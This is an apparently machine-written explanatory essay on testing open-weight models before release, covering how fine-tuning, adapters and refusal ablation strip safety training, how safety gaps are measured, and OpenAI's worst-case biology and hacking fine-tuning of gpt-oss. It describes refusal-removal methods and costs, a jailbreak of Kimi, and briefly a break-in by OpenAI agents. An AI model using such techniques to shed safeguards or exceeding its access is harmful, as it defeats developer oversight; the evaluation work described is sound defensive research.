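# Evaluating the risks of fine-tuning before releasing model weights: what a pre-release assessment should test

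## Why test a fine-tuned version of a model before releasing its weights?

A large language model, such as the one behind ChatGPT, is a program that produces text one small piece at a time. Almost everything it can do depends on its weights, the billions of numbers, adjusted during training, that it uses to turn an input into an output. Developers of closed models keep the weights on their own computers and let people use the model through an app or an API (a connection through which other software sends it requests), while developers of open-weight models publish the weights for download. People often call open-weight models "open source", but the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) points out that most developers who publish weights hold back the training code and data.

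Before publishing a model's weights, a careful developer tests whether the model could, for example, help someone carry out a serious cyberattack or make a biological weapon. But anyone who downloads the weights can train the model further, and the result may do things that the published model would not or could not do. Testing only the published model could miss these risks, so many researchers argue that assessors should do this further training themselves before release and test the resulting model.

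### How training produces abilities and refusals

In pre-training, a model acquires most of its knowledge by learning to predict the next piece of text across an enormous collection of documents. The developer then trains it further to hold a conversation, reason through problems and use tools. This later stage includes safety training, which teaches the model to refuse certain requests, such as those for help with a weapon. Safety training affects whether the model answers such requests much more than it affects whether the model is able to.

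In August 2025 OpenAI published the weights of gpt-oss-120b, a model that will come up often here. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes the usual sequence of pre-training on trillions of tokens (word fragments), with some material on hazardous biology filtered out, followed by reinforcement learning for reasoning and safety training for refusals. Training took 2.1 million hours of computing on Nvidia H100 chips. The finished model is a file of about 61 gibibytes and runs on a single 80-gigabyte graphics processor. Anyone who downloads it gets the result of that training for free and can start from there.

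Fine-tuning trains a finished model further on a smaller set of data or tasks. In supervised fine-tuning, the trainer supplies example inputs with the desired answers, and an algorithm adjusts the weights to make those answers more probable. In reinforcement learning, the trainer supplies tasks and a way of scoring attempts. The model makes many attempts, and the algorithm makes the high-scoring ones more likely. The trainer can reward anything that can be scored, including solving a mathematics problem or complying with a harmful request.

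Neither method has to change all the weights. With a low-rank adapter, the trainer leaves the original weights unchanged and learns a small add-on. For a d-by-d weight matrix W, the add-on consists of two thin matrices, B (d by r) and A (r by d), and the model then computes with W + BA. The add-on holds 2dr numbers, while W holds d². With d = 2,880, the width of the internal representation in gpt-oss, and r = 8, the add-on has 46,080 numbers, roughly 0.6% of the 8.3 million or so in W. Adapters save memory and money, so more people could afford to retrain a published model.

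A dangerous-capability test measures how well a model performs tasks that bear on serious harm. Assessors cannot safely have a model build a weapon, so they mostly use proxy tests, which are harmless tasks whose scores they treat as a sign of a dangerous ability. In one of the tests OpenAI ran on gpt-oss, each question describes a laboratory protocol containing an error and what went wrong as a result, and the model has to propose a fix. A model's score is hard to interpret without a baseline such as human performance. On this test, the median score among 19 scientists with doctorates was 42%.

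### What changes when the weights are public

Besides safety training, the developer of a closed model can protect it by filtering inputs and outputs, watching for suspicious use and banning accounts. The developer loses all of these protections once the model runs on someone else's machine. It can publish a filter alongside the weights, but users can trivially disable it, as Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) observe in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*. Microsoft and NVIDIA likewise write, in a joint paper covered in Help Net Security's *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises* (2026), that safeguards the provider runs "are no longer universally enforceable". The developer also cannot detect patterns of abuse or trace a particular misuse to its source, which Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) put first among the misuse risks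 of open release in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*.

Under its December 2026 policy, DeepSeek, a Chinese developer that publishes its model weights, must test every candidate for open release without the safeguards of its online service, according to *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核* (刘, 2026), an article for the business news outlet Yicai. Such a test still leaves in place the refusals that safety training put into the weights.

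A user who holds the weights can also train away the model's refusals. Tse and colleagues cite evidence that even fine-tuning on ordinary, harmless datasets can accidentally erode a model's safety training. An attacker may not need to do any training, because people already share models with the refusals removed. The model-sharing site Hugging Face lists more than 8,000 models under the search term "abliterated", a word for such models, according to CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*.

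Developers also cannot take back a model's weights once they have released them. Casper and colleagues compare two of OpenAI's releases. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a closed model, then restored the previous version after outside testers found that the new one flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. It cannot do the same with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that had over 3 million monthly downloads when they wrote. Hosting sites can delete a harmful model, which makes it harder for casual users to get, but a motivated person can find a copy stored or uploaded elsewhere. The developer can release a corrected version, but it helps only those who choose to install it.

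I think this is the heart of the case for testing early. -->

There are good reasons to publish weights anyway. Some research into how models work internally needs direct access to the weights, which an API does not give, and outsiders can check a developer's claims. People who could never afford to train a large model can adapt one to a language with few speakers or to drafting medical notes, and can run it on their own machines to keep sensitive data there. More than 70 companies, including Google and Microsoft, argued in a public letter in July 2026 that open weights also help defenders. Hugging Face, for example, used open-weight models to investigate a break-in to its servers by OpenAI agents, because the guardrails on advanced closed models had misclassified its reverse engineering as an attack, CBS News reported. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, disagreed that open weights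 make safeguards easier to develop, and thought the opposite at least as likely. For models too weak to be dangerous, the benefits may outweigh the added risk, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, though this depends on how much risk decision-makers will tolerate.

### Three versions of one model

A developer that finds a problem in a closed model after launch can still act on it. For an open-weight model, the last test that can change the outcome is the one before release, so that test has to cover what other people could turn the model into. This leaves the assessors with three versions to examine:

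- The **released version** is the model exactly as the developer publishes it, with its safety training in place.
- The **refusal-suppressed version** is the model after a change that stops it declining harmful requests. Some laboratories call it "helpful-only".
- The **domain-trained version** is a refusal-suppressed model that the assessors have also trained to be as capable as possible in one dangerous field, such as biology or hacking.

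Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) distinguish the same two steps in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, an OpenAI paper, and call the whole exercise malicious fine-tuning. They note that the second step need not involve malice, since training on general science or cybersecurity can make a model better at attacking as a by-product. Worst-case fine-tuning is a more neutral name.

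Two differences in score follow from this. Write s₁, s₂ and s₃ for the scores of the released, refusal-suppressed and domain-trained versions on the same test. Then s₂ − s₁ is what removing refusals exposes (the refusal gap), and s₃ − s₂ is what domain training adds (the training gain). Take an invented test of 100 questions on a hazardous branch of biology, on which a human expert scores 50:

| Version | Score | Difference from the version above |
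|---|---|---|
| Released | 5 | |
| Refusal-suppressed | 40 | 35 (refusal gap) |
| Domain-trained | 48 | 8 (training gain) |

A score of 5 could come from a model that cannot answer the questions or from one that can but declines. An assessor who tested only the released version would report a tenth of the expert's score and might wrongly conclude that the model has almost no ability in the subject. Here, suppressing refusals raised the score by 35 points, to 40, which shows that much of the ability was already in the weights. Domain training added only 8 more points, but they could change the release decision. If the developer had decided beforehand that a score of 45 would stop the release, the model would pass with refusals suppressed but fail after domain training.

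The refusal gap and the training gain also apply to different attackers, because removing refusals takes comparatively few resources, while domain training takes suitable data, skill and more computing. A training gain of 8 points, from 40 to 48, could easily be chance on a test of 100 questions, because the standard error of the difference is about 7 points if the two results are treated as independent samples. A clumsy method of removing refusals can also damage the model and lower the middle score, which makes the refusal gap look too small and the training gain too large.

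The size of the refusal gap depends heavily on the test. Many proxy tests consist of harmless-looking questions, such as those about laboratory protocols, that are unlikely to trigger refusals, so the gap on them will be close to zero. Wallace and colleagues found substantial refusals on only one of their four main biology tests, a set of long-form questions about creating biological threats. The released gpt-oss scored 0.0 on that test because it refused, while the fine-tuned version scored above the expert baseline.

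### What refusal rates leave out

Developers of earlier open-weight models mostly reported how often the model refused unsafe requests. A business can learn something from these refusal rates about how the model will treat ordinary users, and Wallace and colleagues, who cite the reports on Google's Gemma and Meta's Llama 3, accept that the rates are a useful signal. But they see "one key flaw" in this testing: it covers only the released version, and a determined attacker will modify the model.

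In OpenAI's model card, four models, including gpt-oss-120b and the much smaller gpt-oss-20b, all score a perfect 1.000 for avoiding unsafe answers on the company's standard test of requests for help with violent wrongdoing. On GPQA, a benchmark of difficult science questions, gpt-oss-120b scores 80.1% and gpt-oss-20b scores 71.5%. The safety test doesn't measure this difference in ability, but an attacker who removes a model's refusals can use whatever ability it has.

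The same card restates OpenAI's position that a rigorous assessment should cover "a reasonable range of ways a malicious party could feasibly modify the model". Similarly, the UK AI Security Institute's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* calls worst-case tests after adversarial fine-tuning "a crucial step" for open-weight releases, and *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) says any worst-case assessment must analyze harms under malicious fine-tuning. Casper and colleagues add that testing only the released version can reward developers for superficial safeguards that disappear as soon as someone retrains the model.

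A worst-case result estimates the most that fine-tuning could make a model do, but gives little indication of how many people will achieve it. Many users have neither the skill nor the wish to remove safeguards. Tse and colleagues point out that running and fine-tuning the largest models takes substantial computing and expertise, so the risk from frontier models comes mainly from well-resourced actors. Microsoft and NVIDIA argue, in the paper that Help Net Security covered, that openness alone does not determine a system's risk. These are fair points about likelihood, but they are weakened by the fact that one capable group can fine-tune a model and pass it on to people who could never have made it themselves.

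Testing has also become more urgent as open-weight models have improved. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* put the best open-weight models less than a year behind the best closed models on prominent benchmarks. Developers of closed models were already reporting that their systems were approaching critical risk thresholds, so Casper and colleagues infer that open-weight models could soon cross them.

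Developers need more than a reliable score for the domain-trained version to decide whether to release the model. The score mainly helps estimate absolute risk, which is the risk from what the model makes possible, regardless of what else is available. Marginal risk is the risk the release adds beyond what people can already do with existing models and other tools. A dangerous model may add little risk if a comparable one is already free to download, but the *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that a series of releases that each add little can still substantially increase the total risk.

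## How easily does fine-tuning remove refusals, and how is that measured?

Both absolute and marginal risk depend on what a model can do once it stops refusing, so assessors need a version with its refusals suppressed before they can estimate either. Researchers outside the large laboratories have made such versions at very low cost since at least 2023. Measuring what these versions can do is harder, and a careless measurement can make a dangerous model look safe.

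### Why a little training is enough

Models learn to refuse after pre-training, when most of their knowledge is already in place. *Llama 2* (2023) reports that Meta fine-tuned its chat models for safety with much the same methods it used for everything else. Meta trained the models on safe answers to hostile prompts, then rewarded safe answers over unsafe ones.

After this training, the model will most likely respond to a request for help with a weapon by apologizing. The knowledge needed to answer can stay in the weights, because the training only has to change which response the model gives. Someone who wants to undo the training needs to make answering more likely than apologizing, but doesn't need to teach the model any biology. This change carries over from topic to topic, so it takes far less training than teaching a new subject would.

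Measurements before and after removal support the explanation that safety training suppresses dangerous answers but leaves the underlying knowledge intact. In *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a version of Meta's Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters (the numbers that make up the weights) to stop refusing. The share of questions about biological weapons that it answered rose from 0% to 73%, while its accuracy on a separate test of harmless biology questions stayed at 73%. They also tried refusal ablation, which edits the weights without further training to cancel a pattern of internal activity associated with refusing. The resulting model answered 98% of the questions about biological weapons and scored 74% on the harmless biology test.

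### What removal cost in 2023 and 2024

In *Shadow Alignment*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2023) made safety-trained models produce harmful content by fine-tuning them for one hour on one graphics processor. They tested the method on eight models from five organizations, and the altered models still responded properly to ordinary questions.

Meta had invested heavily in safety training for its Llama 2 chat models. In *LoRA Fine-tuning Efficiently Undoes Safety Training in Llama 2-Chat 70B*, Lermen, Rogers-Smith and Ladish (2023) fine-tuned the largest of these models with a budget under $200 and a single graphics processor. Its refusal rate fell to about 1% on two sets of harmful requests, and the model kept its performance on two general benchmarks. The researchers concluded that testing the risks of fine-tuning should be a core part of any decision to release weights.

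*Badllama 3* (2024) reported that, by mid-2024, removing refusals through fine-tuning cost under $0.50 in computing for the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 and under $2.50 for the 70-billion-parameter version. It also reported that the computing time needed had fallen from hundreds of processor-hours in 2022 to tens in 2023 and minutes in 2024. The changes fit in an add-on file of less than 100 megabytes, which other people can attach to their own copy of the model without any training.

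These figures leave out the skill and time that went into developing the methods. The models were also small by the standards of 2026. Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters according to the news site Forkast, 40 times as many as the larger Llama 3 model in *Badllama 3*. Refusals are harder to remove from larger models. Using eight high-end processors, Dombrowski and colleagues could not run their standard removal software on a model with 405 billion parameters and had to write a separate version. But a model's size offers little protection once one team has removed its refusals and shared the result.

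### How the gap changes with model size

The Safety Gap Toolkit is free software that removes a model's refusals in several ways and measures two quantities in the original model and each modified version. The compliance rate, c, is the share of dangerous open-ended questions that the model answers, as graded by a second language model. The accuracy, a, is the share of questions it answers correctly on a multiple-choice test of related but harmless knowledge. Dombrowski and colleagues call the product c × a the model's effective dangerous capability, and the safety gap is the increase in this product after the toolkit removes the refusals.

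They applied it to Llama 3 models from 1 billion to 405 billion parameters. The table gives their biology results for fine-tuning on harmful examples, and the last column follows from their figures:

| Parameters | Dangerous questions answered, released version | Answered after removal | Accuracy after removal | Safety gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 2% | 58% | 57% | 0.32 |
| 3 billion | 3% | 70% | 67% | 0.45 |
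| 8 billion | 0% | 73% | 73% | 0.53 |
| 70 billion | 18% | 78% | 82% | 0.49 |
| 405 billion | 3% | 80% | 85% | 0.65 |

For the largest model, the gap is 0.80 × 0.85 minus 0.03 × 0.85, or about 0.65, roughly double the gap for the smallest. Testing only the released versions would have revealed almost nothing about this growth, because four of the five models answered 3% or fewer of the dangerous questions.

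The 70-billion-parameter model doesn't fit the pattern. Its gap is smaller because the released version already answered 18% of the questions, so an assessor should report the scores before and after fine-tuning as well as the difference. With refusal ablation, the same model answered 99% of the questions, and its gap was 0.66 instead of the 0.49 measured with fine-tuning. That increase is larger than the difference between the 8-billion and 405-billion models in the table, and an assessor who had tried only fine-tuning would have missed it.

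The product is a rough measure. Each multiple-choice question has four options, so a model that never refused and guessed at random would still score about 0.25. The two factors also come from different questions, so the product will be too high if models answer dangerous questions less accurately than harmless ones, as Dombrowski and colleagues acknowledge. They would have preferred realistic dangerous questions with expert answers, but publishing such a set could be a security risk. They found the same broad trend in Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 models, though two families of models are not enough to establish that it holds generally.

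### Evaluations of the large models of 2026

Several outside evaluations of recent open-weight models did not modify the weights. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai that was probably the most capable open-weight model at its release in June 2026. CAISI downloaded the weights and ran them on its own servers, but it did not test any version with refusals removed. Its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) describes the findings on safeguards as a lower bound, because CAISI measured only how easily someone could misuse the model through prompts.

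Even so, GLM-5.2's refusals depended heavily on the wording of the task. It refused most of CAISI's 30 requests for help with cyberattacks, all written with a plainly malicious or unauthorized purpose, but none of CAISI's 10 tasks that involved building working exploits (programs that take advantage of a software flaw). The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that the nonprofit SaferAI ran its own evaluation and also found that GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive-cyber or dual-use biology tasks.

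A released model that never refuses on a test has no refusal gap on that test. Refusals therefore probably did not lower GLM-5.2's score of 21.4% on the full exploit benchmark, and an attacker who removed them would gain little there. The attacker could gain much more on openly malicious requests.

Other evaluators tested models through prompts or hosted services. The security company Mindgard bypassed refusals in Moonshot's Kimi 2.6 by interfering with its system instructions, and CBS News reported that the exercise took a week. At first the model would explain how to build a bomb but still refused to explain how to plan a bombing. *Kimi K3 Safety Audit* (Agarwal, 2026) compared K3 on Moonshot's filtered service with the published weights on another company's unfiltered service. It also turned on the model's step-by-step reasoning in only one of the two tests, so a difference between the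 results cannot be attributed to the filter alone.

Some evaluators have tested models with modified weights, which is the only way to cover versions whose refusals have been suppressed. *Guardrails Under Test*, the Combating Terrorism Center's pilot study of terrorist misuse, included open-weight models whose refusals had already been removed and found an "almost complete absence of guardrails" on them.

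### Telling a refusal from a wrong answer

A model that no longer refuses a harmful task may still be unable to do it. Forkast reported that Kimi K3's safeguards "did not prevent" it from attempting cyber exploitation and that it helped with exploit development "without pushback". Yet in tests published by NIST, the US standards institute, K3 did not achieve the most serious outcome, running its own code on the target, in any of 41 exploit tasks. The most capable models did so in 20 on average. A test that counted only refusals would have ranked K3 among the most dangerous models.

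The opposite mistake is to treat a refusal as evidence of inability. To avoid both mistakes, an assessor must count refusals, wrong answers and correct answers separately. If r is the share of questions refused and a is the accuracy on the rest, the overall score is (1 − r) × a, so very different combinations of r and a can produce the same score.

Suppose assessors give a model 100 questions on a hazardous subject, together with a control test of 100 harmless questions that need similar skills. They then remove its refusals by a crude method and, starting again from the released version, by a careful one. All the numbers are invented:

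| Version | Refused | Wrong | Correct | Accuracy when it answers | Control test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Released | 80 | 8 | 12 | 60% | 80 |
| Crude removal | 5 | 57 | 38 | 40% | 55 |
| Careful removal | 10 | 36 | 54 | 60% | 79 |

The released version's 12 correct answers are weak evidence of its ability, because it refused 80 questions and might have answered anywhere from none to all of them correctly. Its true score could be anywhere from 12 to 92 out of 100. Its 60% accuracy on the 20 questions it answered is also a weak guide, because the sample is small and the model may have refused the more hazardous questions and answered the milder ones.

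Crude removal produced the fewest refusals, so an assessor who judged the methods by refusal rate would choose it. But it also damaged the model. If the developer had decided that a score of 50 would stop the release, the model would pass with 38 after crude removal and fail with 54 after careful removal. The control test shows the damage, because the score on harmless questions fell from 80 to 55 and the model had no reason to refuse them.

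Suppressing a model's refusals can also lower its scores on other tasks. EdgeRunner AI, which builds language models for military use, wanted its models to answer soldiers' legitimate questions about weapons and violence. In *Measuring and Eliminating Refusals in Military Large Language Models*, FitzGerald, Bates and colleagues (2026) tested the company's model, built on OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, with 221 questions from US Army veterans. It answered 3.0% of them. After the team edited the weights to suppress refusals, it answered 69.5%, and its scores on other military tasks fell by an average of only 2% in relative terms. Stronger editing raised the answer rate to about 93%, but the average loss grew to 14%. With still stronger editing, the answer rate dropped to 82.7% and the model's task scores were down by 34%.

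FitzGerald and colleagues found the damage too uneven for an assessor to correct by scaling the hazardous score back up in line with the control. At one level of editing, the score on a combat-medicine test barely moved while the score on a test about C-130 aircraft fell by 16%. It is safer to discard a damaged version and make a better one. Ready-made versions from the internet can also be damaged. A public copy of Google's Gemma 3 12B with its refusals removed scored 28% lower than the original, in relative terms, on a benchmark of difficult science questions.

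In an extreme case from the Safety Gap Toolkit study, the smallest Qwen model answered 74% of the dangerous biology questions as released, but only 51% after fine-tuning meant to remove its refusals. Its accuracy also fell, from 51% to 45%. The resulting safety gap is negative, which at face value would mean that the attack made the model safer.

The control test should include written answers, because an attacker would mostly need those and multiple-choice questions can miss a decline in them. Fine-tuning left the 8-billion-parameter Llama's multiple-choice accuracy unchanged, but its score for written answers to harmless trivia questions fell from 93% to 70%. With refusal ablation instead, that score was 92%.

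### What automatic graders get wrong

Because these tests produce thousands of answers, evaluators usually have another language model grade them. Many such graders check whether the model complied, not whether its answer would work. CAISI states that its biology safeguards test "assesses compliance and detail, not accuracy", so a detailed but wrong answer would count as fully compliant. For its cyber test, CAISI also counted the relevant keywords in each response, and found that the best publicly known trick prompt tended to make GLM-5.2's responses less detailed. Counting keywords helps catch empty answers, but a wrong answer can still contain the relevant keywords.

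Graders can also mistake complete answers for refusals. FitzGerald and colleagues found that this happened often when a grading model worked alone, apparently because the unsafe content triggered the grader's own safety training. They got better results by first searching for typical refusal phrases and sending only the matching responses to the grader, which sorted them into refusals, evasive answers and admissions that the model lacked the information. Such admissions are evidence of inability rather than refusal. The researchers counted blank responses separately because those probably came from filters outside the model.

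Three grading models agreed with one another on at least 98.6% of these judgments, but they could share the same mistakes, and the team had not yet checked them against answers labelled by people.

Multiple-choice tests can measure a model's knowledge even when it would refuse to answer. Dombrowski and colleagues compared the probabilities that the model gave to A, B, C and D as the start of its response and counted the most probable letter as its answer, even if a refusal was more probable than any of the four. This method does not work for written answers or for long tasks such as breaking into a network.

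### When nobody meant to remove the refusals

Most people who fine-tune an open-weight model want it to do a particular task, such as answering customer questions or reading images, and have no interest in its refusals. If nothing in their training data preserves the refusals, fine-tuning can weaken them as a side effect.

*Safety Fine-Tuning at (Almost) No Cost* (2024) examined the loss of safety in LLaVA, a family of language models fine-tuned to work with images. The training data contained some harmful samples, but retraining on cleaned data restored only part of the lost safety. With the original data, models trained through low-rank adapters were less safe than fully fine-tuned models, although about equally helpful. Small businesses are likely to use adapters, so an assessor should include them.

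The Safety Gap Toolkit study also used training data with only safe responses, many of them explicit refusals. After training on 1,000 such examples, the 8-billion-parameter Llama answered 86% of the dangerous biology questions, up from 0%. Training on harmful examples had raised that figure to 73%. The 405-billion-parameter model went from 3% to 77%, while the smallest Llama rose only to 26%. It is unclear why training on refusals would weaken them, but the new examples, written in a different style, may have displaced the specific behaviors that Meta had trained in. The data came from a collection made for safety research, so these results may not apply to a company that trains a model on its repair manuals, for example.

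A pre-release assessment should test separately for accidental loss of refusals, because it requires neither bad intent nor skill at attacking models. Dombrowski and colleagues describe a scenario in which a well-meaning company fine-tunes a model and offers it to the public, and a malicious user finds that it no longer refuses harmful requests. The malicious user in this scenario doesn't need access to the weights.

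To test for this, assessors can fine-tune the model on several ordinary tasks that customers are likely to choose, then repeat the refusal tests and the control. If refusals drop sharply, the developer can try to make them more durable before release and warn customers to test their own versions before offering them to anyone else.

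## What did developers' worst-case fine-tuning studies do and find?

Removing a model's refusals shows what it can already do, but a skilled attacker might then train it to do more. Before OpenAI published the weights of gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, it tried to find out how much more capable such training could make the model. Wallace and colleagues fine-tuned it to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking, and their paper later appeared at ICLR 2026, a machine-learning conference. Thinking Machines Lab, an American AI company, did something similar with Inkling, an open-weight model it released in July 2026, but published far less about it.

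OpenAI judged its results against its Preparedness Framework, the company policy that sets its capability thresholds. A model has "High" biological capability if it gives novices meaningful help, beyond what they could get otherwise, with making a known biological threat. Wallace and colleagues wanted to know how gpt-oss compared with existing models and how much an attacker could improve it after release.

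The policy also covers a model's ability to speed up AI research. OpenAI did no special training for this, because gpt-oss was not close to the High threshold and its training had already included many software and research tasks. OpenAI did test the released and refusal-suppressed versions, and neither came near the threshold.

### The assumed attacker

Wallace and colleagues imagined an attacker with technical expertise, good reinforcement learning software and a large computing budget, for example seven figures in US dollars. This attacker can collect training data in a dangerous field but could not build a model like gpt-oss from scratch, so it gains a lot from the published weights.

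Such an attacker might be able to afford the computing for a single training run from scratch. At an assumed rental price of $2 an hour, the 2.1 million processor-hours used to train gpt-oss-120b would cost $4.2 million, also a seven-figure sum. But the attacker would still lack the expertise, the data and the money for the trial runs that come before a successful one.

To simulate this attacker, the team used the same reinforcement-learning software that OpenAI uses for its own reasoning models. Few real attackers would have tools this good, though it is harder to judge whether the budget was large enough. The team fine-tuned a near-final version of gpt-oss-120b and always ran it at its highest reasoning setting. OpenAI's model card reports results for the version it released, so some numbers differ slightly between the two documents.

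They first removed the refusals with an extra stage of reinforcement learning that rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests. Refusals fell to nearly 0%. With some adjustments to the training settings, the model kept its score on the GPQA science questions, which suggests that the procedure did little damage to its general abilities. OpenAI had already made refusal-suppressed versions of other models this way.

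### Training for biology

For the biology version, the team trained the model to browse the web and also trained it on expert material. Earlier OpenAI work had found that browsing substantially raises scores on biology tests. The released gpt-oss could already use a browser. To improve this skill, the team had the model alternate between reasoning, searching and reading what it found during training.

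The expert material came from several places:

- public question sets on biology and chemistry, including some on hazardous knowledge;
- OpenAI's own datasets, one of which it had built with the biosecurity consultancy Gryphon Scientific to cover tacit knowledge (practical know-how that people rarely write down);
- the browsing tasks that OpenAI had used to train Deep Research, its tool for long research questions;
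- a new set of laboratory protocols containing deliberate errors.

The team made the last set because in early experiments gpt-oss was furthest from expert level at finding mistakes in protocols. They had o3, one of OpenAI's closed reasoning models, insert errors into protocols from the internet, then trained gpt-oss to find the errors. Wallace and colleagues note that assembling some of this data takes more expertise than a novice would have. Using it still suits a worst-case study, because the novice in the definition of High could download a model that someone more skilled had trained.

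### Results in biology

The team used four main tests. The table compares the fine-tuned model with human experts and with a refusal-suppressed version of o3:

| Test | What the model has to do | Expert baseline | Fine-tuned gpt-oss against experts | Against o3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gryphon Free Response | Write long answers about the five stages of creating a biological threat | About 20% | Above | Below |
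| Tacit Knowledge | Answer multiple-choice questions that require obscure or hands-on knowledge | 80% | Below | 1 point above |
| ProtocolQA | Explain how to fix a published protocol that contains an error | 54% | Below | Below |
| TroubleshootingBench | Find errors in protocols that are not available online | 36.4% | Below | Below |

The baselines differ in kind. On Tacit Knowledge, 80% is the score for the experts' most common answers. Every model OpenAI tested beat 63%, the score of an individual scientist at the 80th percentile, so the fine-tuned model did better than most individual experts. On TroubleshootingBench, 36.4% is the 80th-percentile score among 12 scientists with doctorates. Wallace and colleagues also describe the 54% on ProtocolQA as an 80th-percentile score, but OpenAI calls it a consensus score in the model card. Either way, the fine-tuned model also scored below the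 median expert on that test.

For TroubleshootingBench, a new benchmark, scientists wrote out 52 protocols they had used themselves, changing several steps if a protocol came from a publication, and wrote three questions about each. The model therefore could not have memorized the answers during training or looked them up in its browser. ProtocolQA draws on published protocols, so the team had to block the websites that held them.

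In the paper, Tacit Knowledge was the only test on which the fine-tuned model beat o3, but in OpenAI's model card, o3 has the highest score on it. Because the one-point lead changes sides between two nearly identical versions of a model, the result is best treated as a tie.

The argument that gpt-oss stayed below High relies largely on the comparison with o3. OpenAI had already judged o3 to be below that threshold in biology, so a model that does no better on these tests is probably below it too. But the margin may be thin. METR (2025), a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems and reviewed the study's methods, describes o3 as close to the threshold. That model had beaten the expert baseline on three of four biology tests, all except ProtocolQA. In July 2025, shortly before the gpt-oss release, OpenAI began treating a newer system, ChatGPT Agent, as High in biology.

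The team also compared gpt-oss with three Chinese open-weight models from 2025: DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking. The fine-tuned gpt-oss was generally the most capable of the four, but its lead was small on most tests. It was about level with Kimi K2 on Tacit Knowledge, slightly ahead of DeepSeek's model on ProtocolQA and within the noise of all three on Gryphon Free Response. Its lead over the others was statistically significant only on TroubleshootingBench, where the original gpt-oss also led them.

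These three models had no fine-tuning or browsing, so the comparison understates what an attacker could get from them. In a fairer comparison, the team ran the released gpt-oss without its browser, and at least one of the three scored at or near its level on most tests.

SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological risks, supplied four more tests, covering work with dangerous pathogens, common laboratory methods, problems in virology experiments and rare specialist knowledge. Fine-tuned gpt-oss's average score across the four was about the same as o3's and roughly 3 to 5 points above that of DeepSeek R1-0528 with browsing. The lead over DeepSeek is suggestive at best, because the virology test had only 101 questions, and averaging four tests of that size would reduce the standard error of a difference from about 7 points to about 3.5, assuming the results are independent.

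SecureBio also tested the models with long design problems, agentic tasks, and manual probing by specialists. In these tests, fine-tuned gpt-oss generally did better than DeepSeek's model but was less reliable and less thorough than o3. OpenAI cautions that the browsing software used for DeepSeek's model added some uncertainty. Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking came out too late for SecureBio to include, so OpenAI compared them itself and found them competitive with the fine-tuned gpt-oss.

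### Training for hacking

For the cybersecurity version, Wallace and colleagues used capture-the-flag challenges, in which a player must break into a deliberately vulnerable system or decode something to find a hidden piece of text called the flag. These challenges suit reinforcement learning because a computer can check whether the model found the flag.

The team trained the model on 264 high-school, college-level and uncategorized challenges. They used Cybench, a separate public set, to decide when to stop training, and kept the professional-level challenges for the final test. Without this separation, a high score might only show that the model had learned the solutions to particular challenges.

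During training, the model could run commands on a Linux machine with common hacking tools installed. It also had a web browser, which it could have used to cheat by looking up published solutions to old challenges. To prevent this, the team used o3 to list every website with solutions to these challenges and blocked those sites, along with any page containing a challenge's flag or, in most cases, its name. They saw no cheating through the browser.

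OpenAI made 16 attempts at each challenge and reported pass@12. In general, pass@k is the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds. If a model makes n attempts at a challenge and c of them succeed, the usual estimate is

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts from n. The fraction is the probability that a random choice of k attempts contains no success. If one attempt in 16 succeeds, pass@12 is 75%, and if five or more succeed it is 100%. The model's overall score is the average over all the challenges.

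A model can therefore have a high pass@12 without being reliable. The metric suits an attacker who can keep trying and can tell when an attempt has worked, but it would overstate the model's usefulness if the first failure raises an alarm.

On the professional challenges, the fine-tuned model scored slightly higher than the original gpt-oss, but the difference was within the margin of error. It still scored below o3, though the gap was only 3 percentage points according to the model card.

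OpenAI also used five cyber ranges, which are simulated networks where the model has to carry out an attack from start to finish. In one, the model has to move between several machines belonging to an online shop and exploit a series of weaknesses. Every model, including o3, scored 0% without hints. According to the paper, the models scored zero "unless they were given hints", but OpenAI writes in the model card that no model solved any scenario even with hints.

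Every model scored zero, so the test was too hard to show whether fine-tuning helped. The scores are more informative about absolute ability. Wallace and colleagues would expect a security professional to solve all five ranges, so a model that solves none lacks skills it would need to attack real networks on its own.

### Could an attacker simply try more often?

The team looked for ways to raise the cyber scores with fewer resources. They collected successful solutions from an earlier version of o3 and trained gpt-oss to imitate them. They also had gpt-oss propose several next steps at each point and pick the best. No method raised the score by more than four percentage points or brought gpt-oss up to o3's level.

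An attacker could also just make more attempts. To estimate how many it would take, Wallace and colleagues fitted this formula to their results:

pass@k = 100 × (1 − (1 − p)^(k^α))

Here p is the chance of success on a single attempt, and α accounts for attempts that resemble one another. The formula is the ordinary one for independent trials when α is 1, but if α is below 1, the model tends to repeat its mistakes, so each additional attempt helps less. The team estimated from the fitted curve that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts to reach 75% on the professional challenges.

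The result is very sensitive to α. To illustrate, if p were 0.1, reaching 75% would take 14 attempts with α at 1, 74 with α at 0.6 and 174 with α at 0.5. A small error in fitting the curve could therefore change the answer by a factor of two or more. Wallace and colleagues call the estimate naive, and I would read 367 as "hundreds" rather than as a precise figure.

Whether hundreds of attempts would deter an attacker depends on the target. Someone searching for flaws in open-source software can run the attempts on their own machines, where nobody else sees the failures. Against a company's live network, hundreds of failed attacks would be hard to hide.

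### Why biology gained and hacking did not

Wallace and colleagues attribute most of the improvement in biology to removing refusals and to the browser. The expert data seems to have added less. Even with a dataset aimed at protocol errors, the model scored below the experts on ProtocolQA.

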